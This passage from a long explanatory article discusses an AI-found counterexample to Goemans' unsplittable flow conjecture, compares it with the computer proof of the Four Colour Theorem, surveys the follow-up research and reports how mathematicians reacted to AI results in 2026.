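- If the patch does reach the blue neighbour, it forms a barrier between the green neighbour and the yellow one. He could then swap green and yellow in the patch around the green neighbour, which frees green.

Both swaps are sound, but Kempe's method for a country with five neighbours contains a mistake, which Percy Heawood found 11 years later. In some maps, the recolouring gives the same colour to two countries that share a border.

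Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced his short list of cases with a much longer one. Each item on their list, called a configuration, is a particular arrangement of neighbouring countries. The list has to be *unavoidable*, meaning that any smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of the configurations. Each configuration also has to be *reducible*, meaning that no smallest map needing five colours can contain it. Together, these properties imply that no map needs five colours.

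According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, the list would have had about 8,900 configurations, and Appel and Haken reduced it to 1,936 and then to 1,482. Cook gives the number as 1,834. The counts probably differ because the two men kept shortening the list.

Showing that a single configuration is reducible can take a lot of work. The checker has to show that every possible colouring of the ring of countries around it either extends inwards or can be made to do so by some colour swaps. A ring of 12 countries has 3¹² + 3 = 531,444 colourings in four colours, or about 22,000 if one ignores differences that come only from renaming the colours. Appel and Haken used the computers at the University of Illinois.

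### The objections and the answers

Many mathematicians disliked the proof of the Four Colour Theorem because no person could check it by hand. They also worried about the machines, which stored data on magnetic material that people had woven by hand into a mesh of wires. Ellen Gethner, a mathematician at the University of Colorado, Denver, told Quanta Magazine that the worry was that a surge of electricity might make the computer miss the one configuration that would have spoiled the proof.

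This was a reasonable question. The theorem covers every possible map, so a single irreducible configuration would leave a gap in the proof, and readers could not easily check the computer's result that all the configurations had passed.

Later work dealt with most of this. In 1997 another team found a simpler proof along the same lines that needed only 633 configurations. Mathematicians accepted it immediately, partly because computers had become ordinary tools by then. They still couldn't check it by hand, but the shorter list and a second, separate computation made an unnoticed error much less likely.

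That left the possibility of a mistake in the program. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line. A formal proof of this kind also has to establish that the case-checking procedure is correct, so nobody has to trust the programmers. One still has to trust Coq, but mathematicians use it for many other proofs, so a fault in it would have many chances to show up.

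Cook writes that no proof has ever let a reader see why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, a graph theorist at the Technical University of Denmark, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about it. His colleague Mikkel Thorup uses the term "four-colour disease" for the belief that such a simple statement must have a simple proof. Вильтовский's *Математики нашли быстрый способ решить головоломку, над которой бились 174 года* ("Mathematicians find a fast way to solve a puzzle that had resisted for 174 years") reports Thorup's guess that at least 1,000 mathematicians have caught it and spent months on the problem.

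Thomassen and Thorup, with four colleagues in Denmark, Canada and Japan, posted a third computer proof in March 2026, and Quanta Magazine reported on it in September. Their list has 8,202 configurations, more than five times as many as Appel and Haken's final one. Finding it took months of computing time, and Gonthier remarked that they seemed to have "used electricity liberally".

The extra cases made possible a faster way to colour maps. The method in the 1997 proof finds one configuration, removes it, and then searches the whole map for the next. This takes around n² steps for a map of n countries. The new team found configurations in "flat" regions, where every country has six neighbours, and a computer can remove many of these at once without their interfering with one another.

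This reduced the work to about n log n steps. According to Открытые системы's *Математики радикально ускорили... раскраску географических карт* (2026) ("Mathematicians radically speed up... the colouring of maps"), the team had improved the method again by November, and a map with ten times as many countries now takes ten times as long to colour. The older method would take a hundred times as long.

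The first part of this work won a best-paper award at FOCS 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In 1976 the proof of the Four Colour Theorem was controversial because it relied on a computer to check a list of fewer than 2,000 configurations. The new list is still far too long for anyone to check by hand, but mathematicians had become more willing to leave such a list to a machine.

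### How far the comparison fits Rybin's network

The most obvious difference is that Appel and Haken proved a conjecture about infinitely many maps, while Rybin's single network disproves one. This matters less than it might seem, because Goemans conjectured that a good whole-shipment plan exists for every split plan. Refuting him requires showing that every admissible plan in the network costs too much. A single overlooked path could ruin the argument, just as a single bad configuration could have ruined Appel and Haken's.

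A reader can check the Jacobian counterexample, the other famous one from that July, without ruling out a list of alternatives. Working out where Alpöge's map sends a few points is enough to show that the map can't be undone. The argument for Rybin's network is a little closer to the Four Colour proof, because both reduce the question to a finite list and then go through all of it.

But the 1976 proof had 1,482 configurations to check, and the counterexample has eight routings. The objections of 1976 were all about a list too long for people to check, so they don't apply here. A reader can do the sums for eight routings on paper, where a power surge can't affect them. Afrasyab's program is convenient but not necessary, whereas the 1976 proof depended on the Illinois computers.

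The computers' jobs were also very different. Appel and Haken devised the argument and decided what the machine should test, and the machine tested it. Rybin didn't devise an argument or write a program. GPT-5.6 Pro chose the network, and people then tested it. Cook's remark that machines do what they are told hardly fits this case. In his 58 words, Rybin told the model what to find but not how to find it, whereas a FORTRAN program specifies every step.

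Readers of Rybin's post could check the sums for the network without relying on the language model. His result is therefore no less trustworthy, even though nobody can inspect the model's reasoning the way one can inspect a program. Readers of the Four Colour Theorem's proof in 1976 had to trust the program and the hardware because they couldn't check the conclusion any other way.

The comparison is weakest on understanding. A reader of the Four Colour proof learns little beyond the fact that every configuration passed. In Rybin's network, one can see the reason for the result: any two of the three free routes collide somewhere, but a split plan can use a bit of each. It is harder to explain why this arrangement works when so many others don't.

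A closer precedent is a disproof from 1966, ten years before Appel and Haken. Leonhard Euler had conjectured in the eighteenth century that at least five positive fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for exceptions and found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides are 61,917,364,224. As with Rybin's network, a machine did the searching and anyone can check the result. But Lander and Parkin had told their computer exactly how to search.

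The Four Colour Theorem is a better comparison for AI results that are too long for most people to check, such as the 199-page proof about the zeta function that OpenAI released in October. Mathematicians can't confirm such a proof quickly, so they have good reason to want a Lean version, just as they had good reason to want a Coq version of Appel and Haken's theorem.

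## What specialists in network flows learned from the counterexample

Before July 2026, specialists had proved several special cases of Goemans' conjecture, and nearly everything they had published suggested that it was true. They spent the following months studying two questions that Rybin's network left open, which were why the conjecture fails there and how much of it might still be true.

### What they had proved and expected

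A 1990 method by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos for assigning jobs to machines covers one special case of the conjecture, which came later. In this case, goods travel from the source to a first layer of points and from there straight to the terminals. This is a scheduling problem in which the first-layer points are machines, the terminals are jobs, and the load on the link into a machine is its total working time. Cho and Wein explained the proof of this case in their student project and then described their "unsuccessful attempt" to extend it.

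Martens, Salazar and Skutella showed how to write any split plan as a weighted average of whole-shipment plans whose demands may be off by a factor of up to 2 but are right on average. Doing this with the true demands would have proved the conjecture.

Planar networks, those without crossing links, looked especially promising. In *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs*, Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen divided the split plan into paths that never cross and numbered them in the order they leave the source. Choosing one path for each terminal then became a problem of keeping running totals balanced. They solved it and so proved their version of the conjecture, in which no link's load rises or falls by more than 2D. They called their results "a further positive sign" for the conjecture.

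The journal *Mathematical Programming* published a later version of their paper online on 22 July 2026, the day Rybin posted his network. It had published Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode's proof for series-parallel networks on 29 June.

### What fell with the conjecture

All of these theorems still hold. Rybin's network is itself planar, so, as Afrasyab pointed out, Goemans' conjecture fails even for planar networks. This rules out reducing the planar theorem's allowance from 2D to D, which, before July, one could reasonably hope to do with a better proof.

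Rybin's network also disproved a stronger conjecture. The 1999 theorem had shown that some whole-shipment plan keeps every load from rising by more than D, and in 2022 Morell and Skutella proved that some such plan keeps every load from falling by more than D. They conjectured that a single whole-shipment plan could do both without costing more than the split plan. In this network, every whole-shipment plan that keeps loads from rising by more than D costs more than the split plan.

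Morell and Skutella had also proposed a version without the condition on cost, and Rybin's network is not a counterexample to it. Only the link from s to u has a fractional load above 15, so only its load could fall by more than D. That load is 24, so a plan must send at least 9 units over the link. The 15 units for t3 always cross it, so all four admissible flows also satisfy the lower limits.

Bérczi, Liu and colleagues (2026) disproved the cost-free version a few weeks later, in August, with a scheduling example in *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy*. Jobs arrive in a fixed order, and a split plan divides each job among several machines. The scheduler wants to assign each whole job to one of the machines that share it in the plan. After every job, each machine's total should be within D of its total in the split plan at that point, where D is now the size of the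 largest job.

This can be written as a flow problem in which each machine has a line of links leading away from the source. The exit for the last job is closest to the source and the exit for the first job is at the far end, so the load on each link is the machine's running total after a particular job.

The smallest example in their family that breaks the limit has 13 machines and 24 jobs, each of size 29 or 43. The jobs come in four groups of six. Each group has three machines of its own, and all four groups share one more.

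In each group, the split plan gives the common machine 54 units. Only two of the six jobs can go there, and each has size 43. If both go there, one of the group's own machines ends up at least 44 units away from its planned total at some point, which breaks the limit of 43. So the common machine can take at most one job per group and falls at least 11 units short in each group. After four groups, it is at least 44 units short.

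A whole-shipment plan can stay within the limits at first and still fail later because small shortfalls accumulate. This accumulation doesn't occur in Rybin's network. The scheduling network can't be planar either, since the cost-free conjecture has been proved for planar networks.

Siyue Liu and Victor Reis, who co-wrote the paper, were disproving their own conjecture. In *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (2025), they had proved the scheduling statement for the case where any machine can take any job, and conjectured that it held in general. Nine months later, they and their colleagues reported that AI had found the counterexamples, which they then simplified. They had used two versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5. They verified and rewrote every proof the models produced, so the paper gives proofs as well as counterexamples.

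### Why Rybin's network works

Rybin's readers had received much less explanation. Ge and colleagues complained that the counterexample settled the general claim but "did not explain the object that settled it". Readers could see that the three free paths interfere with one another, but nobody knew which features of the network were essential, whether other numbers would work, or whether the example was an isolated case.

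Their answer starts with a tree, a network in which only one path leads to each terminal. Every split plan on a tree is already a whole-shipment plan, so the conjecture is trivially true. Removing the three costly links from Rybin's network leaves a tree. Ge and colleagues then put links back one at a time. Each link is a shortcut that leaves a terminal's path early and goes straight to the terminal, giving it a second path.

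One shortcut can't cause a failure, because it creates two whole-shipment plans, both admissible, and the split plan is a weighted average of them. At least one of the two therefore costs no more than the split plan.

Two shortcuts can't cause a failure either. Suppose two shipments of size D would overload a link if both took their free paths. The limit on that link is at least D plus whatever the split plan sends over it from these two shipments. Since 2D is above the limit, the split plan must send less than D in total from the two shipments over the link, so their free shares add up to less than 1. Ge and colleagues show that the same is true for shipments of different sizes.

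If the shares are 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the split plan is a weighted average of three admissible plans: one where only the first shipment goes free (30 per cent), one where only the second does (40 per cent), and one where neither does (30 per cent). So again, at least one of these plans costs no more than the split plan.

This argument fails for three shipments. If every pair clashes, each pair of free shares must add up to less than 1, but all three can add up to more than 1. In Rybin's network, the pairs add up to 11/15, 2/3 and 11/15, while the total is 16/15, which is more than any average of admissible plans can reach.

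The shortcuts also have to be in the right places. There are 18 ways to give each terminal one shortcut on this tree, or 12 if one ignores swaps of t2 and t3, whose positions are equivalent. Ge and colleagues proved that only Rybin's arrangement can produce a counterexample. In six of the other 11, some pair of shipments never competes for a link, so the three pairs can't all clash. In the remaining five, two of the clashes would have to happen on the same link, which forces the total of the free shares below 1. Rybin's arrangement works because each pair can clash on a different link.

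#### The four conditions

Ge and colleagues also describe this geometrically. Each whole-shipment plan corresponds to a corner of a cube, with a coordinate of 1 for each shipment that takes its free path and 0 for each that doesn't. In Rybin's network the admissible corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their weighted averages fill a small pyramid in one corner of the cube, where the three coordinates add up to at most 1. The split plan is the point (1/3, 2/5, 1/3), just outside the pyramid. Some set of prices makes every admissible whole-shipment plan cost more than the split plan exactly when the split plan lies outside the pyramid.

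For Rybin's network, this test reduces to four inequalities. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the demands, and let a, b and c be the amounts the split plan sends along the free paths to t1, t2 and t3.

| Condition | Rybin's numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| d1 + d2 > a + b + D | 25 > 24 | t1 and t2 can't both use their free paths |
| d1 + d3 > a + b + c + D | 30 > 29 | t1 and t3 can't both use theirs |
| d2 + d3 > b + c + D | 25 > 24 | t2 and t3 can't both use theirs |
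| a/d1 + b/d2 + c/d3 > 1 | 16/15 > 1 | The split plan sends more than one shipment's worth free |

A split plan on this network gives a counterexample for some set of prices if and only if all four conditions hold. The three conditions ChatGPT wrote in July are the special case in which t1 and t3 are alike.

The inequalities also determine which demands can work. The smallest of the three has to belong to t2 and be more than half the largest. The remaining demand is limited too. If the largest is 15 and the smallest is 10, for example, the third has to be more than 12. Rybin's choice of 15, 10 and 15 is one of many that work.

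This explains the network, but Ge and colleagues found their starting tree by analyzing Rybin's example. A theory built around one example will fit it, so the better test is whether the theory leads to new examples.

### Testing the theory on new networks

Ge and colleagues gave their theory to GPT-5.6 Pro, the model Rybin had used, and asked for more counterexamples. They started with the same seven points and nine links. After about 25 minutes, the model returned six new sets of numbers, none of them a scaled copy of Rybin's. With demands of 16, 12 and 16, for instance, the split plan costs 92 and the cheapest admissible whole-shipment plan costs 96. This gap is slightly wider than Rybin's, both in units and as a percentage.

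The model also found a simple recipe that Ge and colleagues hadn't written down. Choose whole-number demands with the smallest at t2, then set

a = d1 − d2, b = 2d2 − D − 1, c = d3 − d2.

Each pair of free paths then exceeds its limit by exactly one unit, so only the fourth inequality is left to check. Rybin's demands of 15, 10 and 15 give 5, 4 and 5, which is his split plan.

Finding different networks was harder. Ge and colleagues asked the model for a "genuinely different topology", or pattern of links, and after 75 minutes it returned a valid counterexample with four terminals. But removing one terminal and simplifying the result produced Rybin's network again. They then started a new conversation with a stricter prompt that ruled out any network containing Rybin's in this way.

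This time the model succeeded after about 50 minutes. Its network has nine points, with demands of 13, 12, 10 and 13. The load limits rule out two pairs of free paths and one group of three, so the clashes don't form a triangle as they do in Rybin's network. An admissible plan can send at most two shipments free, while the split plan sends the equivalent of 1561/780 shipments free, barely more than two. The split plan costs 1,559 and the cheapest admissible plan costs 1,560. That saving is too small to matter in practice, but the network shows that the conjecture can fail without three mutually exclusive paths.

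When Ge and colleagues repeated the strict prompt with the theory, the model produced another new network, with five terminals. They then ran the same prompt without the theory, giving the model only a description of the problem and of Rybin's counterexample. The model added one junction between the source and the costly links to t1 and t2, and kept all of Rybin's demands, flows and prices. The new network technically satisfied the prompt, but it was essentially Rybin's example, with the same costs of 58 and 60.

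This suggests that the theory helped, although the comparison is two runs against one. Wording also mattered, since the looser prompt had led to a network related to Rybin's even with the theory attached.

Ge and colleagues' largest experiment gives a better idea of how common counterexamples are. They asked the model to start from as many different trees as possible, each with three to five terminals and at most twelve points, and to give every terminal one shortcut. In about an hour it listed 10,045 ways to choose a tree and place the shortcuts. Many of these lead to the same competition for links, so the model only had to search 572 patterns for numbers that produce a counterexample. It found them for 326 patterns.

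| Terminals | Arrangements listed | Arrangements with a counterexample | Tree shapes among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 782 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 9,219 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 10,045 | 2,535 | 94 |

A separate program checked all 77,584 routings in these networks and found no errors. The true number of successful arrangements may be higher, since the search for numbers wasn't exhaustive.

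About a quarter of the arrangements therefore produce a counterexample, and only one of the 2,535 is Rybin's. His network seems unlikely to be a rare exception, since the conjecture often fails for trees with a shortcut to each terminal. Ge and colleagues suspect that a person who had known this method earlier could have found a counterexample fairly quickly.

### Which clashes a network can enforce

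Rybin's load limits forbid three pairs of free paths, and the nine-point network forbids two pairs and a group of three. Afrasyab proved that a network can forbid any finite list of such combinations, as long as each shipment may take its free path when no other does.

In his construction, every shipment has size 1 and each main terminal has its own free path. For each forbidden combination, he adds an extra terminal whose shipment must cross a link on the free path of one of the combination's members. For example, if apples, bananas and oranges can't all go free, the extra shipment must use a link on the free path of the apples, the bananas or the oranges.

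In the split plan, each of these links carries a quarter of its own fruit and a third of the extra shipment. Its load is 7/12, so its limit is 1 7/12, which is too small for two whole shipments. If all three fruits take their free paths, no link has room for the extra shipment. If at least one fruit takes its costly path, the link on its free path has room. The hybrid paths that spoiled ChatGPT's early attempts don't break this construction, because every route to the extra terminal ends with one of these links.

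So load limits can express arbitrarily complicated rules, though they look simple. But a counterexample to Goemans' conjecture also requires the split plan to be cheaper than every admissible plan.

In one of his examples, Afrasyab arranged five shipments in a ring so that no two neighbours could both go free. Keeping the shipments whole costs more than splitting them only if the allowance on each link is below about 0.66D. With the full allowance of D, some plan keeps them whole and costs no more than splitting them. Longer rings are even weaker examples, because this threshold falls towards D/2. Afrasyab says that his examples are not a stronger refutation than Rybin's, and that the underlying idea may already be folklore among specialists. His theorem is mainly useful as a warning to anyone who hopes to rescue the conjecture by showing that load limits can produce only a few simple patterns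 of conflict.

### What is still open

The conjecture fails by one unit on Rybin's network, which raises the question of whether it would hold with a somewhat larger allowance. The table shows what is known after the two disproofs for networks in which goods can't travel in a circle.

| Guarantee for some whole-shipment plan | All such networks | Planar networks |
|---|---|---|
| No load rises by more than D | Proved | Proved |
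| No load rises or falls by more than D | Disproved, August 2026 | Proved |
| No load rises by more than D, and the cost doesn't rise | Disproved, July 2026 | Disproved, July 2026 |
| No load rises or falls by more than 2D | Open | Proved |
| No load rises by more than 2D, and the cost doesn't rise | Open | Proved |

Raising the allowance slightly above D is not enough. One example uses Rybin's links with demands of 16, 12 and 16 and prices of 3, 4 and 3, and sends 4, 6.1 and 4 units along the free paths. Sending any two whole shipments along their free paths then exceeds the original load on some link by at least 17.9 units, almost 12 per cent more than D. The split plan costs 95.6, but with an allowance below 17.9, every whole-shipment plan costs at least 96. For planar networks, the smallest multiple of D that always works is therefore between about 1.12 and 2.

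For networks in general, nobody has shown that any fixed multiple is enough. Swamy and colleagues called this question "wide open" in October 2025. They had found a promising approach to it, proving Morell and Skutella's cost-free conjecture and then adding the condition on cost.

In the second step, the planner picks the cheapest split plan whose loads are within D of the original plan's. If the cost-free conjecture holds, the planner can then convert this split plan into a whole-shipment plan that uses only the same links and changes each load by at most another D, so every load is within 2D of the original.

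The final plan also can't cost more than the original. If it did, the planner could take the cheapest nearby plan, add a tiny fraction of the original plan and subtract the same fraction of the whole-shipment plan. The result would still be a valid split plan within D of the original, and it would be cheaper than the cheapest one, which is impossible.

Since August, the cost-free conjecture can no longer serve as the starting point, but the argument is still sound and works with any other allowance in place of D. Bérczi and colleagues end by asking whether the cost-free conjecture is true with an allowance of 2D. If it is, the argument would give Goemans' statement with 4D, which would still be the breakthrough Swamy and colleagues had in mind. The known counterexamples are far from ruling this out, since larger versions of the scheduling example only push the necessary allowance towards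 1.1D.

The answer also matters for scheduling. Suppose jobs arrive over time, each can run only on certain machines, and the aim is to minimize the longest wait between a job's arrival and its completion. Researchers don't know a fast method that always comes within a fixed factor of the best schedule, but a fast way to keep every load within a fixed multiple of D would provide one. The best guarantee so far is a factor that grows in proportion to the square root of log n, where n is the number of jobs.

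## What the event was taken to mean for mathematicians

The disproof of Goemans' conjecture raised new questions for specialists, such as how much extra load a planner must allow before the cost condition can always hold. But AI also found the August counterexample to the cost-free conjecture, so specialists could no longer assume that people would answer those questions. Journalists had already presented Rybin's post as a story about whether the world would still need mathematicians. That debate began before his post, and over the autumn it shifted mostly to much bigger results.

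### The "last human" Fields Medals

On 23 July, the day after Rybin's post, the International Mathematical Union announced the 2026 Fields Medals, the best-known prizes in mathematics, at its congress in Philadelphia. The winners were Hong Wang, Yu Deng, John Pardon and Jacob Tsimerman (Howlett, 2026, *Four young mathematicians awarded the 2026 Fields Medals*).

Within days people were repeating a remark that these would be the last Fields Medals humans ever won. On 3 August the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV opened an explainer with the remark and asked viewers whether they believed it (帅, 褚 and colleagues, 2026, *AI接连推翻数学猜想，人类还能守住菲尔兹奖吗？*, "AI topples one mathematical conjecture after another: can humans hold on to the Fields Medal?"). The explainer doesn't identify the source of the remark, and its origin is unclear. To show why people might take it seriously, the explainer cites the Jacobian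 and unit distance disproofs and AI's perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It leaves out Rybin's network, although that was only twelve days old.

The remark can't be literally true unless the union changes its rules. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal* explains that the medal goes to two to four mathematicians under 40, so a model can't win one. The remark makes more sense as a claim that nobody will win another medal for work done without AI.

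Even that is probably too early for the next round, in 2030. A winner aged 39 that year will have been doing research since about 2018, so some of the work that the committee honours will predate these developments. But the medal also recognises the promise of future achievement, and there the remark is harder to dismiss, because a committee predicting what a 35-year-old will do next now has to guess how much of it a model will do first.

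Tsimerman made his own guess unusually clear by deciding to work for OpenAI. He announced the move hours after Quanta Magazine published a profile of him to mark the medal. Kevin Hartnett, who wrote the profile, said that it now read "like a requiem for a field". According to the Harvard department, Tsimerman's research will now focus on AI, and he wants to make sure that powerful models stay under control.

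Tsimerman had already written that he expected AI agents to outcompete people at solving hard problems within a few years. He meant problem-solving as opposed to theory-building, an old distinction among mathematicians. Problem-solvers try to answer questions that have already been stated, while theory-builders look for concepts that make a whole group of questions easier. Tsimerman is firmly a problem-solver, and he pointed out that theory-builders have to solve problems too, so they can't expect to be unaffected.

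Tsimerman's move to OpenAI is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because he had just won the biggest prize available to him and OpenAI can pay far more than a university. His forecast about problem-solving has held up well, since an Anthropic mathematician and internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis four months later. But the forecast was about the best results, and OpenAI's models still failed on about nine in ten of the problems behind its October release.

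### A tool, or a division of labour

The milder prediction was that AI would become a tool for mathematicians. In the July article in HuffPost Greece, unnamed experts expected it to help find exceptions in difficult open problems. This was a safe prediction, since a model had found such an exception two days earlier.

CCTV's reporters saw AI as a tool for ruling out false conjectures, an "external brain" that knows every branch of mathematics, and a way to search old papers for theories that scientists could use. They expected people to go on proposing conjectures, inventing concepts and building theories.

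帅 and colleagues liken a counterexample to a single black swan, and write that AI can save mathematicians years or decades of fruitless work by finding one early. The comparison with a scout fits Goemans' conjecture well, because specialists had spent about a quarter of a century trying to prove versions of it.

The theorems mathematicians proved about special cases of the conjecture still hold, so the time they spent on it was not all wasted. An earlier counterexample would have saved the effort of people trying to prove the full conjecture, but nobody can say how much effort that was, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts.

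The other half of CCTV's division is weaker. Its reporters wrote that AI couldn't yet prove frontier conjectures by itself in most cases, and they left proposing conjectures to people. But OpenAI had announced its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture more than three weeks earlier. The program Graffiti.pc had also been generating conjectures for years, and Hempstead had put ChatGPT to work on its list the same week as Rybin's post. People may still have better taste, since a program can produce conjectures that nobody wants to work on, but this is a smaller claim than CCTV's.

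Ge and colleagues have better evidence for a division of labour because they tried one. In the cycle they describe, a machine runs many trials, people extract a general principle, and the machine uses that principle to search better. The history of this counterexample closely follows that pattern. GPT-5.6 Pro found the network in hours. Ge and colleagues then developed a theory of it, published in November, which the model used to find many more examples in about an hour.

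People did the slow part, but that doesn't show that they were needed for it. The paper is less clear on this point than its recommendation suggests. Ge and colleagues conclude that their experiments reveal "AI's strong capacity for mathematical generalization", which is very close to the job their cycle gives to humans. The model also found the recipe for new numbers by itself, which is further evidence of that capacity. To show that people have to do the abstracting, somebody would need to ask the models that companies released that autumn for the theory as well, and see them fail.

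Researchers may want to keep the human step even if a model can do it, because anyone who wants to understand why the conjecture fails has to work through the explanation, whoever writes it. The press gives a different reason for having mathematicians, which is that machines can't do their jobs.

### Worries that were older than July

Mathematicians had organised before any of the July results. In September 2025 a group of them met historians, philosophers and AI researchers at a workshop in Leiden. The resulting *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, calls for action on the challenges AI creates for mathematical research. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it the same day. A companion paper by five mathematicians and researchers makes recommendations about values, research practice, teaching, technology and ethics.

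More than 3,000 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by the time Gowers published his blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* in July. Gowers had attended the workshop but didn't sign, and he wrote that this wasn't really because of any concrete disagreement. According to the declaration's website, Jim Portegies presented it at the Philadelphia congress on 26 July, four days after Rybin's post. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, also presented it there. CCTV reported that Tao warned the congress of an unprecedented "crisis of values" in mathematics.

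News articles that week were calmer. In a piece on the Jacobian counterexample that Monash Lens republished from The Conversation, Melissa Lee of Monash University expressed no fear for jobs, training or credit. She thought AI might turn out to be as valuable for discovering unexpected mathematical objects as for constructing proofs, and left open what this would mean for human mathematicians.

She did mention that nobody outside Anthropic knew how Alpöge had prompted the model or what it had replied. Rybin avoided that problem with his own result a few days later by publishing the whole conversation. His result was small compared with the big AI results of 2026, but unusually open.

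The history of Goemans' conjecture shows the worry about training more clearly than Lee's article does. As part of a student project, Cho and Wein tried unsuccessfully to extend the proof of a special case. Many people learn to do research through projects like this. Supervisors need problems that are hard enough to be interesting but not so famous that a student has no chance, and a company can now attack thousands of such problems.

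A student given the same project today could get the counterexample from ChatGPT in minutes. The student would then know that the general statement is false, which Cho and Wein didn't, but might never learn the scheduling proof. But the counterexample has also raised new questions that students could work on. For example, anyone who can write a short program can try to narrow the range for the smallest load allowance that always works in planar networks, although a model can try this too.

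### The Fields medallists' declaration

The mood became much worse in September. China Newsweek's *“你想毁掉自己的职业生涯吗？”* ("Do you want to ruin your career?", 2026) reports that Yu Deng, one of July's four medallists, had posted some half-joking advice for anxious colleagues at the start of the month. He thought the mathematical world had become restless and told people considering another career to let the noise pass. He wrote that it wouldn't be too late to decide in a year or two.

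On 8 September OpenAI announced its result on the equations of fluid motion. An unreleased model had directed about 10,000 agents working in parallel for about 88 hours. They found a vortex that spins inwards while its core shrinks and stretches like a strand of spaghetti, faster and faster, until the equations can no longer describe it.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had published results on closely related problems about twelve hours earlier. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of putting more effort into the problem after hearing of their progress. He also said he had used OpenAI's coding tool on unpublished drafts, and he suspected that the company's model had been exposed to them. Priority is still in dispute, and the dispute also involves Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed a strategy that both teams built on.

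Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories included Tao, Deng, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. They objected to AI companies using open problems as benchmarks for how capable their models are. They argued that this had harmed mathematics and the people who do it, because mathematicians seek conceptual understanding. Howlett wrote in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration reflected growing alarm among many mathematicians.

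Once a company has shown that its model can settle a conjecture, it has little commercial reason to spend months finding out why the conjecture was true or false, because a benchmark requires only a right answer. Rybin's network is a fair example of the resulting gap between answer and explanation. It is also a hopeful one, because people who had no part in the original search did explain it, months after the answer.

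Curtis McMullen of Harvard, who signed the declaration, compared the fluids episode to mountaineering when he spoke to China Newsweek. In his analogy, Buckmaster and Alpöge had camped high on a mountain, perhaps a few months from the top. OpenAI, looking for a good place to land, saw their camp and dropped a team of mechanical climbers there, who reached the summit first. He said the company could do this only because its helicopter flew higher than everyone else's.

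His complaint combines two issues. OpenAI may have used other people's progress without proper credit, which would be wrong whether machines or graduate students did the work. It also had resources that nobody else had. It ran ten thousand agents for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time, on a model that no university could use. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the Université de Montréal responded to this kind of inequality by proposing publicly funded AI infrastructure for academic research.

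Neither complaint applies to Rybin. As far as the published record shows, no other team was close to finding the same network, and the specialists who knew the conjecture best were trying to prove it. Rybin had worked on the problem for weeks without getting far, then disproved the conjecture with a model that anyone could pay to use.

The declaration is presumably the open letter Lemire was answering in his post on the Four Colour Theorem. He took its main point to be that mathematicians form a community that trains young people. A list of solved problems leaves this out. If machines solve the problems that used to build a young mathematician's reputation, universities will need another way to decide whom to train and employ.

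Alongside the protest, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton began in the same month to advise AI companies on how they deal with mathematical research, and OpenAI on how to release results from an internal model. Its nine members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had also signed the declaration. The main international body for applied mathematics published a statement that favoured active engagement with AI and presented mathematics as the source of the checks and error estimates that AI systems need.

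Kevin Buzzard's experience that month was less bitter than Buckmaster's. He was leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check in full. Claude finished one in 11 days, largely by itself, and Buzzard examined it and wrote that Anthropic had "beaten me to it". The proof is about 13 million lines long and nobody is going to read all of it, so it confirms that the known proof is correct but does little to help people understand it.

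HuffPost Greece was still following the story on 8 October, when it covered OpenAI's release of more than 370 solutions and scientists' reactions (Ζώταλη, 2026, *OpenAΙ*). The article's summary quotes a question about how to make human understanding of mathematics part of responsible scientific work.

### The race over unique games

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that on the day the medallists published their declaration, Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, got a text message asking whether he was close to proving the unique games conjecture, one of the most famous problems in theoretical computer science. He thought it was a joke, but more messages followed. People believed OpenAI had a proof and might publish it any day, and the senders suggested that he publish any results of his own now.

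The conjecture is about puzzles with many rules. Suppose every guest at a large party has to wear one of ten colours, and each rule links two guests so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some choice of colours obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. You can pick a colour for one guest, follow the rules from guest to guest, and start again with another colour if the rules clash. Each connected group of guests needs at most ten attempts.

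This method fails if even a few rules must be broken, because one bad rule early in the chain spoils everything after it. According to the conjecture, no clever replacement exists. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish a party where some choice obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one where no choice obeys more than 1 per cent. A proof would show that the approximate methods people already use for many practical problems are the best possible.

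Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of the proof. It was the second race that week, after the one over fluids. Nobody working on Goemans' conjecture had faced a similar race, because Rybin's post came without warning.

Researchers have always hurried when they heard that a rival was close. In September, however, the rival might have been a company with thousands of agents, and a rumour alone was enough to change when people published. Hurrying protects a claim to have been first, but it leaves less time to check a proof and to write the clear exposition that the medallists were asking for.

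### Careers and hiring

In July, PCWPlus had reported Rybin's view that mathematicians would still have jobs. He was talking about whether the work would exist, but young researchers also have to ask who will get to do it, since a university could keep all its professors and still stop hiring. Deng's advice to wait a year or two is also easier to follow in a permanent post than on a contract that ends next summer.

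Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers compete for a limited number of academic posts, and they stand out by publishing results. A long list of papers will be weaker evidence of its author's ability if a model could have produced most of the results. A hiring committee could respond by reading only a few of a candidate's papers and asking the candidate to explain them.

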